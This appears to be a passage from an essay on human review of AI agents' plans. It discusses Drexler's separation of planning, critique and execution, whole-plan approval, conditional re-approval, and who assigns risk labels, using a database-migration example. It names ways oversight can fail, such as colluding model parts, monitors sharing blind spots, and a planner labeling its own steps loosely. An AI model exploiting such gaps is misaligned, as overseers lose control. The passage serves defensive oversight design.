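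Finally, to limit approval fatigue, they would let routine steps run without interruption and ask people to justify their approval when a step is uncertain or unexpected. This agrees with the load calculation above, but it again depends on a sorter that can detect uncertain steps.

### Drexler's separation of planning, evaluation and execution

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed organizing AI systems more like an institution than a single agent. Several models would propose plans, others would criticize them, and separate systems would carry out limited tasks with budgets and schedules. Other systems would monitor the results so that people could revise the plan. In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose among the plans with advice from AI.

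For the database move, three models might each write a plan, and a critic might object that one plan never tests the copy. The system that carries out the chosen plan could have permission to copy records but not delete them. This form of separation of duties would prevent the planner from labeling its own steps. Drexler also suggests rejecting poorly explained plans, which seems a sensible way to save reviewers' time.

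But Drexler's proposal separates roles without requiring a different model for each, so the same large model could propose the plan and criticize it. In the comments on *the open agency model*, Drexler's original post, one reader objects that nothing rules out collusion between the parts, and that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every part is sound. Drexler later responded to the collusion objection that critics and monitors have opposing roles, different training and limited communication with each other.

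This is a reasonable defense against deliberate cooperation. It is weaker against shared ignorance, because a critic that tries hard to find faults may still miss those its training left it unable to recognize. Different training should help, but the studies of shared errors suggest that buying models from different companies provides only part of the difference Drexler's defense requires.

Another reader doubts that choosing among proposals gives people much control. Picking one of eight plans conveys at most three bits of information about what a person wants, while a plan may contain thousands of details. The reader would rely more on repeated feedback. With the database plan, for example, saying "include the closed accounts" would be more useful than choosing among eight plans that all leave them out.

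### Approving the whole plan

Reading the whole plan is the most direct way to catch a fault that no single step reveals. A person who saw all four database steps together might well ask how anyone would know the copy was complete.

Approval of a plan doesn't prove that anyone asked whether its steps could be undone. *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a system whose coding plans were approved by engineers 82% of the time, and points out that approval doesn't show how carefully the engineers read or understood them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show how carefully they read or understood them either. *Waypoint* adds that a list of steps doesn't reveal which ones rest on guesses. For example, "Copy the customer database" doesn't state the guess that the copy will include closed accounts. *Waypoint* therefore recommends that plans state their assumptions, where the information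 came from and what counts as success. The shop could then require the number of accounts to match, including closed ones, before the agent continues.

A good plan can also go wrong when it is carried out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats choosing the right subgoal and giving a tool the right inputs as separate problems. Someone who approves "delete the original" can't know whether the agent will later name the right database. In 2017, a GitLab engineer with a sound plan ran a delete command on the wrong machine. One-way steps therefore need a second check just before they run.

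Doing both for every plan would take too long. Reading all 200 plans at ten minutes each would take 33 hours, not much less than spending a minute on every step. But the 48 one-way steps are in at most 48 plans, so reading only those plans adds no more than eight hours, for a total of at most 16. The company would still miss harm that builds up from steps that each look reversible, so it should also read a sample of the other plans.

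### Pausing part of a plan and asking again

A reviewer who doubts one part of a plan can pause only the work that depends on it. Under the procedure in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent that finds an unresolved choice with serious consequences asks about it before starting any work that depends on the answer. If a reviewer doubts that the copy is complete, the agent can postpone the switch and the deletion but keep drafting the message to customers.

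This works only if the plan records which steps depend on which, and some dependencies are easy to overlook. The message can be sent without the closed accounts, but if it announces the old system's shutdown date, it commits the shop to a schedule before anyone has settled the doubt. A cautious rule would hold every one-way step until all open questions are answered. The agent in this procedure also looks for the ambiguities itself, so it won't ask about a guess it doesn't recognize as one.

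An approval can also become outdated. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* reuses a completed review only while the evidence behind it stays the same. The shop could approve the deletion on condition that the account numbers match and somebody has successfully restored the copy within the past day. If either condition stops being true, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again.

Second reviews add little work if few steps change. If a quarter of the 48 one-way steps need one, reviewers spend two more hours a day. But agents revise their plans often, and people who have to approve every new wording will probably stop reading. The approval should therefore depend only on the facts that make the step safe, such as which database the agent will delete and whether its backup copy works.

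### Taking the labels away from the planner

The software that runs an agent's tools can assign the first label from a list that people have checked, and treat any unknown tool as a one-way door. The planner may suggest a stricter label but not a looser one. This removes the conflict of interest, though unknown tools will add to the reviewers' load until somebody classifies them. A list also can't update a label that changes over time, as the switch's does. To handle the switch, the software would have to count the new orders and ask for approval once switching back would take more than, say, an hour.

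If a second AI model assigns the labels, it may misjudge the same steps the planner does. Ghanem prefers ordinary programs where they can do the job, because a program that counts records doesn't share a language model's assumptions. But the program checks only what somebody wrote it to check. It can confirm that every active account is in the copy, and the shop will still lose its closed accounts if nobody has specified that the tax return needs them.
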